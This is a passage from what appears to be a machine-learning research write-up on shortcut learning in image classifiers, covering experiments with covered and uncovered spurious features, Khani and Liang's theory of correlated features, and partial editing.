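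The check for damage matters because a faulty edit can replace the bird while keeping its old label. Alavi added such errors deliberately. With these errors in 5% of the edited images, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered, and from 98.2% to 96.8% when both shortcuts were covered.

This too follows from the sum of evidence. If the bird always reveals the class except for 5% of wrong labels, its salience falls to 2.94. The uncovered watermark's salience of 2.20 would not outweigh that alone, but only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, and this imbalance adds another 1.32 against the smaller class. Alavi first left out the imbalance and predicted that training with only the background covered would tolerate 10% of faulty edits. The corrected limit of 3% fits the results, but Alavi derived it after the original prediction failed.

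### Eight shortcuts, four of them covered

Training that covers several shortcuts might teach a network to ignore irrelevant cues in general. To test this, Alavi added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog images: a second corner patch, a central mark, a stripe and a small checkerboard. Training covered only the original four.

The network did not learn a general resistance to shortcuts. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on the 15 groups where at least one new shortcut conflicts and all the original ones are aligned. Eleven of these groups got significantly worse and none improved. The other four were the groups with only one conflicting shortcut, which the three remaining aligned ones could still outweigh. Covering the four new shortcuts instead lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 48.6% on groups where only the original ones conflict.

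Covering all eight raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 68.6%. But accuracy on the 15 groups was then 72.5%, still 17 points below ERM, because ERM had been getting many of the images right with the help of other shortcuts. A developer who looked only at these groups would conclude that mitigation had failed.

This experiment also showed a weakness in tests that count changed predictions. Randomizing any one of the eight shortcuts changed at most 1.3% of ERM's predictions, because the other seven outweighed it. PEEL found no shortcuts in three of five runs when it used changed predictions to choose edits, but found all eight in every run when it used changes in the score.

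### Correlated features and an earlier theory

Under other conditions, removing one spurious feature does increase a model's reliance on another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved this for linear regression with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data exactly. They study the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, since gradient descent tends towards such solutions.

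The example has three core features and the target *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃. The spurious features are *s*₁ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₂ and *s*₂ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₃. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = *z*₃ = 0, so *s*₁ and *s*₂ are both 1 and *y* is 2. The smallest weights that fit it are 2/3 each on *z*₁, *s*₁ and *s*₂. Without *s*₂, the smallest weights that fit are 1 each on *z*₁ and *s*₁, so the weight on *s*₁ rises from 2/3 to 1.

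Predictions get worse for examples in which *z*₂ varies. The true weight of *z*₂ is +2, but through *s*₁ the model in effect gives it a weight of −2 when it uses both spurious features and −3 when it uses only *s*₁.

The two spurious features can replace each other because they are identical in the training data. Alavi's theory excludes this by assuming that shortcuts are independent within each class. Suppose instead that the background and the object always conflict with the label in the same 5% of images. Together they provide only as much evidence as either one alone, 2.94, so a classifier might give each a weight of 1.47. Randomizing the background would leave the object as the only source of that evidence, and its weight would double to 2.94.

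Cues in ordinary photographs probably lie between these extremes, so a model could lose the support of the removed shortcut, rely more on the remaining ones, or both. UrbanCars, whose attributes are independent, is closer to Alavi's case.

Khani and Liang also tested a small network on 1,000 CelebA portraits. The network predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick from the photograph and separate inputs for earrings and hair colour. To measure reliance on earrings, they counted a prediction as robust only if it was right for both values of the earring input. Removing the hair colour input lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 83.5% and robust accuracy from 68.5% to 66.7%, so the gap between them grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points. Accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

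These changes have the predicted direction but are small, even though they are averages over 50 runs. The photographs still showed each person's hair, so withholding the label did not remove the cue completely. (The paper's results table mislabels some of the attributes, and this description follows its text.)

### Partial editing and learned features

Alavi's calculations also assume that training randomizes the covered attribute in every image. If training randomizes it in only half, a background that was aligned in 95% of images is still aligned in 72.5%, which gives it a salience of about 0.97. In the worked example, the margin when only the object conflicts would then be about 0.78, and the classifier would still be right. In simulations of the linear model, randomizing the attribute in every image produced 98% of the predicted losses, while randomizing it in half produced only 35% of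 them.

Results for neural networks were less consistent. Editing half the images made little difference on Waterbirds-2S. On the four-shortcut images, the changes still had the predicted signs, but worst-group accuracy with all shortcuts covered was 40.3% instead of 70.9%. GroupDRO's results on UrbanCars suggest that methods that reweight images may also neutralize a shortcut only partly, so the theory applies to them less exactly.

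A network also has to learn its features, which a linear model takes as given. On the four-shortcut images, retraining only the final layer of an ERM network on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% when PEEL retrained the whole network. The ERM network had learned almost nothing about cats and dogs, so a new final layer had little core evidence to use. On Waterbirds-2S, where pretraining had already supplied features for recognising birds, retraining only the final layer reached 95.7%.
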